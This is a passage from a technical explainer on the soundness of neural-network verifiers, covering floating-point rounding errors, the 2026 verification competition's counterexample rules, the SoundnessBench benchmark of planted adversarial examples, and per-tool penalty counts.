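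In an extreme case, rounding can change the output completely. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216, or 2²⁴, to its input and then subtracts the same number. Over the real numbers, it returns its input, so a verifier can prove that the output is at least 0.75 for inputs from 0.75 to 1. But in single precision, the next number after 2²⁴ is 2²⁴ + 2, so the sum rounds to 2²⁴ for all these inputs, and the network outputs 0.

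Trained networks rarely contain such constants, and their rounding errors are usually tiny, but these errors can still decide the label where the margin is close to zero. Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit this systematically. They found adversarial examples for trained networks where a complete verifier had reported that none existed. They also constructed networks whose rounding errors make an incomplete verifier return a wrong result.

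One response is for the verifier to always round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that errors in its own arithmetic can't produce a false proof. For the proof to cover the deployed network as well, the verifier must also widen the bounds by the largest error the network's own operations could make. In the example with 2²⁴, the first sum can be off by 1, which widens the output range from [0.75, 1] to [−0.25, 2]. The verifier then correctly fails to prove that the output is at least 0.75.

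PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound with respect to floating-point arithmetic, but only when it runs on a CPU. They chose a machine with a GPU for the 2026 competition, so the claim may not cover all of PyRAT's verdicts there.

A verifier can also encode the floating-point operations bit by bit. Each operation is a fixed function of bits, so a Boolean formula can describe its rounding exactly. The formula becomes much larger, because every multiplication turns into a circuit of many gates. The proof also applies only to one sequence of operations, and another processor or software library may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the sum.

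Fully binarised networks mostly avoid rounding errors, since each unit only counts, and computers handle whole numbers of that size exactly. For other networks, we can ask for a proof that the margin stays above a small positive number instead of above zero, but this works only if we also have a reliable limit on the rounding error. The example network's margin is at least 1 for ε = 7/4, far more than any rounding error in so small a calculation.

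### Counterexamples near the boundary

Rounding also makes a "satisfiable" answer harder to check. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, which effectively changed the question. Suppose the query for the example network has ε = 1.99999. The network is robust, since ρ = 2. But the input x = 2 lies only 0.00001 outside the box, so a small tolerance would make it a valid counterexample. A tool that proved robustness and a tool that reported x = 2 could then both be right.

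In 2026 the organisers therefore required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. They ignored any output values the tool supplied and ran the network themselves with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the resulting outputs also satisfied their constraints exactly, the organisers accepted the counterexample as correct and penalised any tool that had reported a proof for that query.

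If the outputs missed their constraints by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but its counterexample could not be used against other tools. In the example, x = 1.99999 is inside the box and has a margin of 0.00005, so a tool reporting it and a tool with a correct proof would both get ten points. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise and note that the reference run is also a rounded calculation. A counterexample very close to the boundary could be valid on one machine and invalid on another.

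### Planted counterexamples

These rules expose a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues created SoundnessBench, the collection of networks with planted adversarial examples, to test verifiers without having to find one. They placed each example near the edge of its box, at least 98% of ε from the original input. Training stopped pushing a planted example towards the wrong label once that label led by 0.01, because a larger lead would have made the example easier for attacks to find. To keep the rest of the box robust, they trained against attacks from the latest 300 rounds rather than only the newest one.

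They then gave each of four verifiers 100 seconds per query. The table below shows how many false proofs each way of running the tools produced on the 206 queries with hidden counterexamples.

| Verifier | Splitting ReLUs or other activations | Splitting inputs | Default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 | 7 | – |
| NeuralSAT | 10 | 4 | – |
| Marabou, 2023 version | – | – | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | – | – | 0 |
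| PyRAT | – | – | 0 |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT all occurred on networks with average pooling and came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools use to compute bounds. The library computed bounds as if neighbouring pooling patches never overlapped or left gaps. This was not true of the networks in the test, so the library returned wrong bounds, and it gave no warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou failed on networks with tanh units and on transformers. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it interacts with Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown. The 2024 version had no errors, but this result covers fewer queries because that version does not support transformers.

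Comparing tools with each other can miss a bug they share. The shared bug led two verifiers to the same false proofs, which a majority vote could have confirmed. SuperSimple, in the 2026 competition, also uses auto_LiRPA, so its agreement with these tools is not fully independent evidence either.

A good result on SoundnessBench is also limited evidence that a tool is sound, because a tool that runs out of time on every query makes no errors. On ordinary inputs to the networks with one convolutional layer, PyRAT proved 25% of the queries and α,β-CROWN proved up to 45%, so PyRAT may have had fewer chances to make an error.

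In the competition's 2025 version of the benchmark, every query had a counterexample, so Kaulen and colleagues could treat any reported proof as a likely bug. The 2026 version appears to mix queries that have counterexamples with queries that don't, since five tools each received credit for exactly 14 proofs out of 60 queries. Mixing them makes it harder for developers to tailor a tool to the expected answer.

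### The penalties of 2026

Ladner and colleagues publish one count per tool that combines incorrect results with missing or invalid counterexamples. In the regular track, eight of the 13 tools received penalties:

| Tool | Penalised answers | Answers credited as correct | Benchmarks with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | 661 on sentence classification, the rest on 16 others |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 | 86 on sentence classification, 8 on SoundnessBench |
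| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 | 54 on sentence classification, 4 on three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 7 on slanted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 | image generation |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | SoundnessBench |

We can't read these figures as counts of false proofs. Agate received no credit for any counterexample, which fits its developer's account of a bug that corrupted them. Such a bug does little harm because users can detect it by running the network once on the counterexample. A false proof is more dangerous because users have no simple way to notice it.

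On sentence classification, Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN each answered all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 86 penalties and credit for 390 proofs, so at most 28 of the penalties can concern the remaining provable queries. At least 58 therefore concern queries that have a counterexample. On those, NeuralSAT either reported a false proof or returned an invalid counterexample, but which of these happened can't be determined from the published totals. The single penalty for α,β-CROWN, on a benchmark its own team had proposed, is equally ambiguous.

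Rounding may explain some of the penalties on SAT ReLU. Every solution there has y₁ exactly 1 and y₂ exactly 0, so it meets both constraints with no margin, and even a tiny rounding error in a bound can wrongly exclude it.

An unsound tool can still receive few penalties, as SobolBox did. It samples inputs and searches around the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it may report "unsatisfiable", although its developer states that such answers are unsound. It received credit for 204 proofs and only two penalties. On the image-generation benchmark, it received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool. Most of its guesses were probably right, but the competition cannot distinguish a correct guess from a proof. NNV received no penalties, but it also includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

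The same problem affects ACT's 200 proofs on the transformer benchmark. Zhou and colleagues recall that Marabou also reported proofs for every query on that benchmark in 2023, and the organisers later found them unsound. ACT compares its bounds with sample runs of the network to detect errors, but samples can miss a wrong bound just as attacks can miss a counterexample. Checkable proofs would settle such cases, and Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal of the competition is to require them for "unsatisfiable" answers.
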